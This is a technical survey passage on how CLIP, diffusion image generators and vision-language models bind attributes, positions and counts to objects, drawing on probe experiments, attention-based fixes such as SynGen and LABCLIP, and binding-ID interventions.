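When CLIP chooses the wrong caption, the error alone doesn't show which encoder is responsible. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore trained linear probes separately on image vectors and caption vectors, using a different probe for each kind of object. The cube probe, for example, had to predict the cube's colour. Each CLEVR scene contained two different shapes out of a possible three, each in one of eight colours, which gives 192 combinations. They tested the probes only on combinations left out of training, although the training data may have included, for example, the same red cube next to a different object.

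| Test set | Image vector (%) | Caption vector (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR solids | 96 | 100 |
| Animals (PUG:SPARE) | 95 | 100 |

In an earlier set of animal pictures, an animal's colour depended on which side of the image it was on, so a probe could find the colour from the animal's position. To avoid this, Koishigarina and colleagues created PUG:SPARE, where any of the eight colours can appear on either side.

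They compare these scores with a chance level of 12%, which is too low a baseline. A probe could detect which two colours are present, but not which object has which, and pick one of the two at random. The two objects have the same colour in an eighth of CLEVR's combinations, so this strategy would be right in 1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2, or 56%, of cases. The image probe's 96% is still far above that.

As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained new encoders to list the colours in a scene without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for captions. Because 85% is well above 56%, the supposed bag-of-words text encoder must have kept some of the pairings. The control therefore separates the two kinds of encoder clearly only for images.

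More objects made the task harder, particularly for images. With up to ten objects, the accuracy of caption probes stayed above 80%, while that of image probes fell from about 90% to about 60%. A probe counted as correct only if it named every colour of a given shape, a criterion that also gets harder to meet as objects are added.

Koishigarina and colleagues also adapted the visual search test from *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*. A linear classifier had to detect a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, using only CLIP's image vector. The classifier was over 80% accurate with up to 35 objects, whereas matching the image to captions did no better than chance.

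This search result is weaker evidence of binding than it looks. Without the target, there are as many red things as cubes. Adding a red sphere increases the number of red things but not the number of cubes. A classifier could therefore detect the target by subtracting the amount of "cube" from the amount of "red", without any information about which features belong together. The two-object probes don't have this problem, because swapping the colours leaves the amount of each feature unchanged.

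### A linear map that improves the match

If both vectors contain the pairings but in different directions, rotating or stretching one of them might make them line up. Koishigarina and colleagues tested this with a method called LABCLIP, which leaves both encoders unchanged and multiplies the caption vector by a matrix *A* before taking the dot product:

s(I, T) = i · (At)

The matrix *A* starts as the identity, so the initial scores match CLIP's. Training then adjusts it with the usual contrastive loss, but each batch of *B* images comes with 2*B* captions, which include the correct ones and versions with the attributes swapped. For ordinary photographs, the researchers made the wrong captions by shuffling nouns and adjectives. With vectors of length 768, *A* has 589,824 numbers to learn, compared with about 428 million in the full model.

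The table compares LABCLIP with CLIP and with a fully fine-tuned version of CLIP. On the photographic tests, the fine-tuned version is NegCLIP, and both NegCLIP and LABCLIP were trained on COCO.

| Test | CLIP (%) | LABCLIP (%) | All weights fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, correct or swapped caption | 58 | 95 | 100 |
| PUG:SPARE, correct or swapped caption | 50 | 94 | 100 |
| ARO attribution | 63 | 69 | 71 |
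| ARO relation | 63 | 82 | 81 |
| SugarCrepe, swapped words | 62 | 74 | 75 |
| ImageNet, naming the main object | 56 | 46 | 53 |

On the rendered scenes, a single linear map, *A*, removes most of the confusion. Accuracy also rises when the model has to find the right caption among all those in the set, from 36% to 93% on CLEVR and from 6% to 90% on PUG:SPARE. Since *A* receives only the caption vector, that vector must already contain the information about which attribute belongs to which object. The gains on ARO attribution are much smaller, and the relation score is open to the same doubts as NegCLIP's. The drop on ImageNet suggests that the map makes the model somewhat worse at recognizing single objects.

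Koishigarina and colleagues also compared the directions that the image and caption probes used. Applying the map raised the cosine similarity between them from 0.20 to 0.75 on CLEVR and from 0.09 to 0.65 on PUG:SPARE. This fits the idea that the pairings were present but misaligned.

Another comparison supports the view that the training shortcut causes the misalignment. Without swapped captions in training, LABCLIP still reached 95% on CLEVR and 90% on PUG:SPARE. In those datasets, captions in the same batch reuse a few colours and objects, so the model has to learn the pairings to tell the captions apart. COCO captions rarely overlap in this way, and the COCO version trained without swapped captions scored only 64% on ARO attribution and 59% on relations, about the same as CLIP or worse.

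LABCLIP still fails to bind attributes to objects in pairs it never saw during training, such as a brown cube in Lewis and colleagues' data. On those pairs it got 1.29% right, and a fully fine-tuned CLIP got 0.25%. If there were five captions to choose from, as in the example above, guessing would give 20%, so both models must have strongly favoured wrong answers, probably pairs they had seen. When Koishigarina and colleagues redistributed the scenes so that every pair appeared in training, LABCLIP reached 94.3%.

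### How much one vector can hold

*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) concludes that it is not. Its argument starts from the geometry of CLIP's vectors, which lie on a sphere in *N* dimensions, while the world contains far more than *N* objects, attributes and arrangements of them. LABCLIP shows that a single dot product can still represent binding for a small set of objects and attributes. Eight colours and three shapes form 24 pairs, and a 768-dimensional space can give each pair its own direction, perpendicular to all the others.

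The 28,175 attribute-object pairs in MIT-States cannot all have perpendicular directions in 768 dimensions. Their directions could still be almost perpendicular, since two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of only about 1/√768, or 0.04. But each additional object in a scene adds interference from these small overlaps, and because the vector has a fixed length, each pair's component gets smaller. One vector can therefore represent some bindings, but it becomes less reliable as the number of objects grows.

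Probes by Michalkiewicz and colleagues show how severe the loss can be. In their test of small targets among distractors, described above for SigLIP, the target swaps features with another object. The swap preserves the total amount of each colour and shape, so a probe could not solve the task by subtracting "cube" from "red". In CLIP, probes on a single image vector were right both before and after the swap at most 8.7% of the time, not far above chance. A "foveated" probe, which first selects a location in the image, scored 99.2%.

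The foveated probe combines the patch vectors through attention, as described earlier, using a single query *q*. It learns *q* only from whether the final answer is right, without being given the target's location. Because it selects patches before combining them, the distractors hardly dilute the target.

Averaging also makes the probe's answer depend on irrelevant objects. In SigLIP, a probe on the average patch vector became 28 points more accurate when the number of distractors with the target's shape increased from one to three. Adding distractors with the other possible target shape lowered its accuracy by 25 points. The probe seems to have relied on how common each shape was in the whole scene. The foveated probe's accuracy stayed between 97% and 99%.

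The advantage is smaller on photographs. Michalkiewicz and colleagues asked for the colours of two objects of the same kind, for example "What color is the above animal?" and "What color is the below animal?". With CLIP, a probe that received the question and a single image vector got both answers right in 4.2% of cases, and one that used the question to choose patches did so in 17.7%. Even a probe that received the patches inside the correct object's box reached only 31.3%. Noisy colour labels explain part of this low score, so the test does not cleanly measure how much binding information CLIP keeps in photographs.

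These results show that a linear map can repair only some of CLIP's binding errors. CLIP's image vector contains the pairings for two large objects, and LABCLIP can use them. But for a small object in a crowded scene, most of that information is missing from the vector, and no change to the captions can recover it.

### Spatial relations

The caption vector is itself a weak point for spatial relations. Garg and Shani generated captions of up to five sentences from annotated photographs and changed one detail, such as "A cup is on a table" to "A cup is beneath a table". They trained a linear probe to predict the relation or colour in the original captions, then tested whether it predicted the new one after the change. They scored the probe by its accuracy minus chance. They ran the same test on word counts, which contain no information about word order.

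| Input to the probe | Colour | Spatial relation |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's caption vector | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Word counts | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| CLIP's vectors at the changed words | 0.92 | 0.93 |

CLIP's caption vector keeps nearly as much information about colour as word counts do, but less than a fifth as much about spatial relations, so describing CLIP as a bag of words overstates what it keeps about them. A probe at the relation word identifies the relation almost perfectly, which shows that the text encoder represents it, but most of that information does not reach the caption vector.

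Long captions account for part of the loss. When the input was only the changed sentence, CLIP kept 52% of the information that the word counts contained about the relation and 98% of what they contained about colour. The loss also occurs with descriptions written by people, where CLIP kept 31% for relations and 97% for colour, so artificial wording is not the cause.

Identifying the relation is also easier than identifying which object is where. Garg and Shani swapped the objects in captions, turning "cat on mat" into "mat on cat", and trained a probe to tell the original captions from the swapped ones. The probe was 57% accurate, compared with 50% for a word-count baseline. Some of that small advantage may arise because the original captions usually describe more likely scenes.

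This helps explain why LABCLIP's success with colours did not carry over to spatial relations. On What'sUp's photographs of objects on, under or beside one another, CLIP scored 31%, as did LABCLIP trained on COCO. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained the map on half of the spatial test data, it reached 54% on the other half. The map can recover some spatial information from the pooled vectors, but much less than it can for colour.

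## Attribute leakage in image generators

An image generator has to solve the binding problem in reverse. Given the prompt "a yellow cat and a white dog", it must put each colour on the right animal. In an error called attribute leakage, it may instead draw a yellow dog or give both animals yellow patches.

Most of the generators in this research are diffusion models. During training, the model receives a picture with random noise ε added to it and learns to predict the noise. Its inputs are the noisy picture *z*ₜ, the step *t*, which indicates how much noise there is, and the prompt's token vectors *C*. The loss is the average squared error of the prediction:

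L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(zₜ, t, C)‖²

To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise and removes part of it, typically 20 to 50 times. The early steps largely determine the layout. Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open generators, works on a compressed version of the picture called the latent, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

The prompt influences each step through cross-attention. This is the same attention calculation as in a language model, except that the queries come from image regions and the keys and values come from the prompt. If *x*ᵢ is the vector of region *i* and *c*ⱼ the vector of token *j*, then

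qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ,  kⱼ = W_K cⱼ,  vⱼ = W_V cⱼ

The attention weights Aᵢⱼ follow from these queries and keys by the usual formula, and region *i* receives Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ. A word's weights across all regions form a map of where it affects the picture. Ideally, the maps for "yellow" and "cat" cover one area and those for "white" and "dog" cover another.

The dog can turn yellow in three ways. The text encoder may already have mixed "yellow" into the vector for "dog". The dog's region may attend to the word "yellow" in cross-attention. Or the dog's region may copy the color from the cat's region in self-attention, where image regions exchange information.

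### Mixing in the text encoder

Stable Diffusion 1.4 and its larger successor SDXL use CLIP text encoders, but they keep a vector for every token instead of one for the whole caption. Each token can attend only to earlier ones, so in "a yellow cat and a white dog", the vector for "dog" can contain information from "yellow", but the vector for "cat" can't contain information from "white". CLIP also pads every prompt to 77 tokens with copies of an end token. If each word in this example is one token, the start token and the words take up eight places, and end tokens fill the other 69. Each end token can contain information from the whole prompt.

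Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Token Merging for Training-Free Semantic Binding in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, tested this route in SDXL with the prompt "a cat wearing sunglasses and a dog wearing a hat". They encoded the full prompt but gave the generator only the vector for "dog". An object detector's score for sunglasses, averaged over 100 images, was 69.6%, so the "dog" vector contained information about the cat's sunglasses. With only the end tokens, the score was 75.0%. With the full prompt, it was 22.6%, which suggests that a token's content shows up much more strongly when the generator receives that token alone. The experiment shows that the vectors mix information about different objects, but it doesn't measure how much of the leakage in ordinary images this mixing causes.

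ToMe changes the token vectors in two ways. For the running example, it would add the vectors for "yellow" and "cat" into one composite token, and do the same for "white" and "dog", so that each animal and its colour share one attention map. This works because CLIP's text vectors are roughly additive. It would also replace the end tokens with those from the prompt "a cat and a dog", which carry no colour information.

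Together, these two changes raised SDXL's colour-binding score only from 0.637 to 0.658. A question-answering model judges the images, and scores range from 0 to 1. Adding a loss that concentrates each composite token's attention in a smaller area raised the score to 0.753, but using the same loss without the merged tokens lowered it to 0.598. Concentrating attention seems to help only when the token has the right content. Hu and colleagues did not test the end tokens separately from the merging in their ablation, so the end tokens' share of the gain is unknown.

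Structured Diffusion Guidance, an earlier method that Weixi Feng and colleagues published in 2023, encodes "a yellow cat" and "a white dog" separately and uses the resulting vectors as values in cross-attention. This should keep "yellow" out of the value for "dog", but in human evaluations it made almost no difference.

### Attention to the wrong word

Those evaluations come from *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models* (Rassin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023), which compared several methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Two of the methods correct the attention maps during image generation without changing the token vectors. At each early step, they compute a loss from the maps and adjust the latent slightly to lower that loss.

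The first, *Attend-and-Excite* (2023), mainly addresses a different error, in which the model leaves out one of the objects. Its loss is

L = maxₛ (1 − maxᵢ Ãᵢₛ)

where *s* runs over the chosen words, usually the nouns, and Ã is the slightly blurred attention map. The loss is high if any noun has no region that attends to it strongly. It would make sure that "dog" has a place in the picture, but nothing in it keeps "yellow" away from that place.

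Rassin and colleagues' own method, SynGen, does address this. A grammatical parser finds the pairs (yellow, cat) and (white, dog). One part of the loss pulls the two maps in each pair together:

L_pos = Σ D(Aₘ, Aₙ), summed over all pairs of a modifier *m* and its noun *n*

The other part pushes each pair's maps away from those of the words *u* in the set *U*, which contains every word that doesn't belong to that noun:

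L_neg = −Σ (1/|U|) Σᵤ ½ [D(Aₘ, Aᵤ) + D(Aₙ, Aᵤ)]

For "yellow" and "cat", *U* includes "white" and "dog". To compute the distance *D*, SynGen scales each map to sum to 1, then averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, over both directions. SynGen minimises L_pos + L_neg during the first 25 of 50 steps. Stopping sooner left binding errors, and continuing longer blurred the images.

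People then judged whether each attribute appeared on the right object and whether it appeared on a wrong one. The simple prompts in the table resemble the running example, and each natural caption uses at least two colours to describe different things.

| Method | Simple prompts: on right object (%) | Simple prompts: on wrong object (%) | Natural captions: on right object (%) | Natural captions: on wrong object (%) |
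|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 59 | 69 | 53 | 27 |
| Structured Diffusion Guidance | 56 | 68 | 51 | 30 |
| Attend-and-Excite | 82 | 64 | 56 | 26 |
| SynGen | 95 | 24 | 64 | 14 |

The figures for right and wrong objects can add up to more than 100%, because a colour can appear on both animals. Attend-and-Excite put far more attributes on the right object in the simple prompts, mostly because it rarely left an object out, but it hardly reduced leakage. SynGen cut leakage by about two thirds without changing the text vectors, which means that much of the leakage must depend on where words act in the picture. However, SynGen changes the whole latent at each step, which also affects self-attention, so its success doesn't show that cross-attention alone caused the leakage.

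Editing tools have the same problem. In *Dynamic Prompt Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that the cross-attention map for one object in a photograph often spreads to a similar object or to the background in Stable Diffusion 1.4. An edit meant for a cat can then also change a dog in the same photograph. They reduced the spread by adjusting the nouns' vectors at each step until the maps overlapped less.

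### Why a perfect attention map is not enough

Suppose the dog's region attends only to the word "dog", with a weight of 1. It then receives that word's value, W_V c. If the text encoder has mixed in a small amount *r* of "yellow", the region gets approximately

W_V (dog + white + r · yellow) = W_V dog + W_V white + r · W_V yellow

The attention weights determine how much of each vector a region receives, but they cannot remove part of a vector. The end tokens are a worse source of leakage because each contains both colours and has the same value for every region, so any region that attends to them receives some yellow and some white.

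Mun, Nam and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion-based Image Editing* with an edit that should produce "a red diamond and a golden apple". They encoded each phrase separately, took the end tokens from "a diamond and an apple", as ToMe would, and used masks to restrict each phrase to its own region. The masks directed the attention of the object words to the correct regions, but the apple still had diamond-like decoration. The replacement end tokens no longer contained colours, but they still contained both objects. This probably also explains why Structured Diffusion Guidance had so little effect, since it separates the phrases but keeps the original end tokens.

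Removing the content of the end tokens does not work either. When Mun and colleagues replaced them with zeros, or with the end tokens of an empty prompt, image quality dropped sharply, apparently because the generator relies on them for a summary of the scene. Their solution, ALE, gives each object its own end tokens. In the running example, the dog's region would receive values only from "a white dog", including that phrase's end tokens.

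The evaluation of ALE measured leakage between objects by the CLIP similarity between each edited object and the description of another. ALE scored 15.3, compared with 16.7 to 17.4 for four other editing methods. The size of this improvement is hard to judge, because even a perfectly white dog has some similarity to "a yellow cat". The test covers 3,000 edits of only 20 images.

### Copying between image regions

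In self-attention, the keys and values come from the image itself, so regions that look alike tend to exchange information. A dog's ear resembles a cat's in shape and texture, so it could pick up the cat's colour. Omer Dahary and colleagues proposed in 2024 that this blending between similar objects is a cause of leakage.

In *SPDiffusion*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) traced how a bear playing chess with a mouse got mouse-like ears in an SDXL image. In cross-attention, both animals' regions attended to the word "mouse". In self-attention, the region of the bear's ear then attended to the mouse's ear. When the researchers prevented the bear's region from attending to "mouse" in cross-attention, it also stopped attending to the mouse's ear, and the bear looked like a bear. The cross-attention error therefore caused the copying in this image. This may not be true of other images, and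 two animals that look alike from the start might blend without any such error.

*DeLeaker* (Ventura, Toker and colleagues, 2025) finds each object's region from early attention maps. It then weakens attention between different objects, both from image to text and from image to image, and strengthens the link between each object's words and its own region. On 1,130 examples of leakage that people had verified, it outperformed every method in the comparison, including some that received extra information about the scene. Because it changes both kinds of attention together, the result does not show how much image-to-image attention contributes.

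### Newer generators

Most of the methods above were developed for U-Nets, which combine convolutions with attention layers. Many newer generators instead use diffusion transformers, which consist mainly of attention layers. They also replace or supplement CLIP with a larger text encoder, such as Google's T5. In T5, every token can attend to every other, so the encoding of "cat" can now include information from "white" too.

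In practice, a word's vector usually adds little to the image from the rest of the prompt. Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Follow the Flow* with FLUX-schnell, a diffusion transformer that uses T5. They encoded a full prompt, kept the vectors of one word or expression, replaced all the others with padding and generated an image. A VLM then checked whether the image showed anything else from the prompt that was absent when the expression was encoded alone. This happened in 11% of 15,950 pairs. The VLM's answers matched people's in only 81% of the cases people checked, so the figure is approximate. In "a green dog", for example, the vector for "dog" carried no visible green. This prevents one kind of leakage, but the dog's region must then get its colour from the separate word "green", which makes correct cross-attention more important.

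Mixing can change which object the model draws. Given "bats fly around a baseball stadium", FLUX tends to draw baseball bats instead of the animals. Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 such prompts and replaced the ambiguous word's vectors with ones from a short phrase such as "bats fly". The share of wrong interpretations fell from 94% to 14% in FLUX-schnell and from 79% to 20% in the related model FLUX-dev. A method that confines each object to a box reduced it only to 43% and 39%, respectively. The researchers had selected prompts that caused errors, so the starting figures don't measure how common such errors are. The prompts also tested word meanings, so the benefit for colours may be smaller.

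Attributes also still leak through attention. *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models* (Polaczek, Kraicer and colleagues, 2026) studies LTX-2, a diffusion transformer that generates video and sound together. When prompted for a talking parrot on a silent pirate's shoulder, the model gave the pirate parrot-like features and made him speak. Correcting the attention to the text restored the pirate's appearance, but he kept speaking until the researchers also corrected the attention between sound and video. All three routes for leakage therefore remain possible in transformers, and a model that generates sound has an additional one.

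### How generators place objects

Spatial relations need information from the text encoder that colours do not. In "a yellow cat to the left of a white dog", neither animal's name indicates where it should go. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained small diffusion transformers from scratch to draw two coloured shapes in one of eight arrangements, such as "red square above blue circle". Some models received T5 vectors, while others received a fixed random vector for each word plus a code for its place in the sentence, so no word's vector contained information about the other words. Without the position code, the random-vector model placed the shapes correctly 21% of the time, because its input did not indicate which shape the prompt named first.

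With random vectors and word order, the largest model learned a two-stage procedure. First, an attention head in layer 2 matches the relation word to positions on the canvas, marking the regions where the first object should go. For "above", its attention is strongest at the top and fades towards the bottom. For "below and to the right", the pattern is the sum of those for "below" and "right". A head in layer 4 then makes the marked regions attend to the word for that object's shape.

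Disabling the first head's attention to the relation word cut spatial accuracy from 67% to 33%. Disabling the second head's attention to the shape words cut shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. To test whether the second head uses the marks, the researchers added the first head's output to plain position vectors that contained no picture. This was enough to make the marked positions attend to "square".

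The models with T5 worked differently. Hiding the relation word from the generator had little effect, while hiding the second shape word lowered accuracy on shapes, binding and relations by about 50%. T5 had already copied the relation into that word's vector. Wang and colleagues approximated this vector as a sum:

V(second shape word) ≈ V(shape 2) + V(colour 2) + V(shape 1) + V(relation)

The sum accounted for 73% of the variation in the vectors. When the researchers subtracted the component for "lower left" and added three times the component for "lower right", the objects moved accordingly and kept their shapes and colours. Kaplan and colleagues' test would probably miss this kind of mixing, because it looked for the objects and attributes of other words, not for relations.

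This shortcut makes the T5 models fragile. Putting "the" before the second object lowered their spatial accuracy from 81% to 50%, while colours stayed on the right shapes. The models with random vectors were unaffected, at 84% and 86%. The extra word slightly changes the vector of the second shape word, and the generator apparently treats the change as a different relation.

These models were trained only on images of two shapes on a grey background. When Wang and colleagues applied the same analysis to PixArt-Sigma, a generator trained on ordinary images, it placed objects with any reliability for only 8 of 30 pairs. They still found a few attention heads that seemed to handle spatial relations, and they found information about the relation in both the relation word and the object words.

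### How generators follow numbers

A prompt such as "twelve cats" names only one kind of object, so attributes can't leak from another kind, yet generators often get the number wrong. *Same Layout, Different Count*, by Yue and Vance (2026), tested five open models on everyday objects. For each object, they started from the same noise and changed only the number in the prompt. People who didn't know the prompt counted the objects in each image. Yue and Vance then calculated how often the larger number produced more objects, leaving out ties. A model that ignores the number would score about 50%.

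| Model | Text encoder | Larger number gives more objects, 2–8 (%) | Larger number gives more objects, 12–25 (%) | Exactly right, 12–30 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | T5 and CLIP | 90 | 47 | 0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | CLIP and T5 | 80 | 57 | 4 |
| SDXL | CLIP | 89 | 65 | 3 |
| FLUX.2 klein | Qwen3 | 89 | 73 | 13 |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL | 99 | 78 | 21 |

All five models follow the requested number when it is small. Above ten, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 seem to ignore it, while FLUX.2 klein and Qwen-Image follow it roughly. Most of the other differences between the models are uncertain because each was tested on only 16 kinds of object. The two best models use language models as text encoders, but they also differ from the rest in many other ways.

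Stable Diffusion 3.5 does not reliably draw large numbers of objects correctly, even though its text encoder retains information about the number. A linear probe on the prompt's CLIP vector put large numbers in the right order in 89% of pairs. Changing "twelve" to "twenty-five" in the prompt kept the layout but changed the count about as much as new random noise would, and in no consistent direction. When Yue and Vance replaced only the fine details of the starting noise, the layout also stayed the same, and the count changed about two thirds as much as when they changed the number. Neither strengthening the number's effect nor fine-tuning the model on images with known counts made it follow large numbers reliably.

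The model can draw large groups if it receives the number as a layout. Yue and Vance arranged copies of an object in a grid, added noise and let the model finish the picture. People counted the right number of objects in 59% of these images, compared with 4% when only the prompt gave the number. Describing the same grid in words, as in "arranged in three rows of four", hardly helped. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help* (2025) found a similar result in commercial generators. Rewording the prompt as a multiplication, a sum, a grid or a list of positions lowered accuracy in 15 of 16 combinations of model and wording. The accuracy of Imagen 3, the best of the four models, fell from 58% to between 26% and 49%.

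## Binding identifiers shared by image and text

A language model has to bind things even without an image. If a text says that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, the model should answer "Bangkok" when asked where Bob lives. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) found that language models do this by adding matching labels, called binding IDs, to the vectors of words that belong together.

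Let *Z* stand for the residual-stream vectors at a word, across all layers. For pair number *k*, counting from 0, Feng and Steinhardt propose that

Z(name) = f_E(name) + b_E(k)
Z(country) = f_A(country) + b_A(k)

The vector *f* encodes the content, such as "Alice" or "France", while *b* depends only on *k*. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose label has the same *k* as Bob's. These labels would also solve the problem of the red square and the blue circle. If "red" and "square" have label 0, and "blue" and "circle" have label 1, matching the labels pairs red with the square and blue with the circle.

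Feng and Steinhardt tested two predictions of this proposal on LLaMA-30B, an open language model from Meta. One is factorizability, the prediction that only the content and label in a word's vectors affect the answer. Suppose a second text starts with a person who lives in the capital of Japan. Copying the vectors for "Japan" over those for "France", with all other vectors fixed, should make the model place Alice in Tokyo, because "Japan" also has label 0. The model's answers changed as predicted.

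The other prediction, position independence, is that a word's apparent position in the text should not matter if labels do the binding. The model applies rotary position codes only when it computes attention, so Feng and Steinhardt could swap the apparent positions of "France" and "Thailand" without changing their vectors. The model still matched each person with the right country. Moving a country to a later position made it a slightly more likely answer for both people, which Feng and Steinhardt treat as a separate bias.

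The labels also work across tasks. In texts with three pairs, the researchers replaced the labels with ones computed from other texts. Accuracy was 88% with labels from the same task, 80% with labels from sentences about food and 71% with labels from sentences about coloured shapes. Random vectors gave 31%, about chance level. In a multiple-choice task, however, the language model Tulu-13B stored each option's letter directly in the vectors of the option's text instead of using such labels.

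The labels may be little more than order numbers. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found directions in language models' activations that mainly encode whether a pair comes first, second or third, and showed that shifting activations along these directions changes the binding. This is compatible with position independence, because an order number already stored in a vector stays there when the rotary code changes. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine language models of 2 to 72 billion parameters and found that order is a reliable cue for binding pairs near the start or end of a text but not in the middle, where the models also rely on the words themselves and on pointers to the answer.

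### The Shapes task

Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025), in *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, tested whether an image and a text can share binding IDs. They gave LLaVA-OneVision-7B, an open VLM, an image of two objects, such as a green sphere and a red cube, and a text stating that the green object contains item P and the red object contains item I. They then asked the model what the sphere contains. The text before the question does not mention a sphere, so the model needs the image to connect the sphere with P.

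If binding IDs make this connection, the vectors should have the following form:

| | Label 0 | Label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Image tokens on the object | f(green sphere) + b_O(0) | f(red cube) + b_O(1) |
| Colour word | f(green) + b_C(0) | f(red) + b_C(1) |
| Item letter | f(P) + b_I(0) | f(I) + b_I(1) |

Saravanan and colleagues first repeated the factorizability test, replacing the sphere's image tokens with those of, say, a cone from another image. When asked about the cone, the model answered P, even though the cone's colour no longer matched the text, so it can't have produced this answer by comparing colours again at the question. Replacing the vectors for P with those for another letter made the model answer with that letter. Exchanging the apparent positions of the two objects' tokens did not change which item the model matched with each object.

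The most direct test is to swap the labels and leave the content alone. The researchers could not observe b_O(0) or b_O(1) separately, but they could estimate the difference between them. They took two images in which the same green sphere was object 0 in one and object 1 in the other, and subtracted:

[f(green sphere) + b_O(1)] − [f(green sphere) + b_O(0)] = b_O(1) − b_O(0)

The content cancels, leaving Δ_O, the difference between the labels. Real vectors also contain other information, for example about the second object, so the researchers averaged over many such pairs. The shapes, colours and letters in these pairs, such as pyramids and gold, did not appear in the test, so Δ_O could not depend on the test objects.

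Adding Δ_O to the sphere's vectors and subtracting it from the cube's should then exchange their labels:

f(green sphere) + b_O(0) + Δ_O = f(green sphere) + b_O(1)
f(red cube) + b_O(1) − Δ_O = f(red cube) + b_O(0)

The sphere now has the same label as item I, so the model's answer should be that the sphere contains I. The researchers estimated the differences for item letters and colour words in the same way. As a control, they used random vectors of the same length.

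| Labels swapped | Accuracy for object 0 | Accuracy for object 1 | Accuracy with random vectors, either object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Object | 0.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Item | 0.05 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Colour | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Object and item | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Object, item and colour | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

An answer counts as correct if the model gives the right item a higher probability than the other one. Accuracy near zero after the swap means the model almost always chose the other object's item, since random answers would have given about 0.50. Swapping both the object and item labels restores the match, because the sphere and P then both have label 1.

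The colour swap has no effect because the question asks for the item that goes with a shape. After the swap, the sphere and P still share label 0, and only "green" has label 1. The model needed the word "green" earlier to match P with the sphere, but the vectors for P already contain that match by the time of the swap. The swap would also have no effect if colour words had no binding IDs. A question about what "the green object" contains would distinguish the two explanations, but Saravanan and colleagues asked only about shapes.

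The experiment covers one model and images with two objects, so it does not show whether the labels stay distinct in crowded scenes, where binding errors are common. The objects were also always in the same two places, so Δ_O includes any difference between the vectors for those places. The object's label may be its location, as research on position IDs suggests. The position test does not rule this out, because it changed the rotary codes in the language model but not the location information that the vision encoder had already put into the vectors.

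### Adding marks to the image

If VLMs bind through shared labels, visible labels might help them. When Izadi and colleagues drew the lines described earlier across images, they also numbered the resulting rows. In a further test on flat shapes, GPT-4o counted correctly in 17% of the original images, 19% with lines alone, and 32% with lines and row numbers. Row numbers made little difference in visual search, where scores were 0.73 with them and 0.70 without. They may matter more for counting because the model has to keep track of which rows it has already counted.

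Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Grounding IDs*, studied what such marks do inside the model. They divided each image into four rows with lines, put one of the symbols &, #, $ and @ beside each row, and used the same symbols in the prompt. They proposed that the objects in a row acquire a shared label, which they call a Grounding ID, from the row's symbol.

To test this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they used images with a symbol and an object in each row, and asked questions such as what was in row @. They then copied the objects' image-token vectors between images, leaving the symbols' vectors unchanged. For example, the vectors of a green square in row @ of one image might replace those of the object in row & of another. When asked about row @ in the second image, the model answered "green square", although the square's vectors were now in row &. Across all the swaps, the model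 named the object beside the symbol in 2% of cases, down from 100% before, and in 98% it named the object that had been beside that symbol in its original image.

The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B and another open model, InternVL3.5-8B, showed the same effect less consistently. Their answers followed the original symbol in 73 to 93% of cases, depending on the model and whether the question was about colour or shape.

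In a further test, the second image had a different set of symbols, such as + and %, and no row &. When asked about row &, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still named the object copied from a row marked & in 86% of the cases where it had correctly answered "none" before the swap. The object's vectors must therefore contain information about the symbol itself, not just the row's location.

Grounding IDs differ from the binding IDs that Feng and Steinhardt describe, which do not depend on any word's content. A Grounding ID is independent of the object's colour and shape but can be predicted from the symbol. The vector difference between two symbols points in much the same direction as the vector difference between objects in their rows. Hasani and colleagues therefore compare Grounding IDs to a mechanism that *Mixing Mechanisms* found in text, which uses the words themselves.

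Marks help most in crowded scenes and when they appear in both the image and the prompt. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B's F1 score for listing the objects in an image. F1 combines the share of listed objects that are in the image with the share of objects in the image that the model listed.

| Marks | 10 objects | 15 objects | 20 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| In the prompt only | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
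| In the image only | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| In both | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Shared labels probably explain only part of the improvement, and much of it seems to come from dividing the scene into smaller groups. With 20 objects, about five share each row's symbol, so the symbol can't distinguish them. Symbols placed on the objects themselves gave a score of only 0.29, although marking each object should help more than marking rows if labels were all that mattered.

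Qwen2.5-VL-7B counted correctly 30% of the time without marks, 43% with lines and 53% with lines and symbols. But Izadi and colleagues had measured only 6 to 9% for the same model without marks, in supposedly the same setup, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

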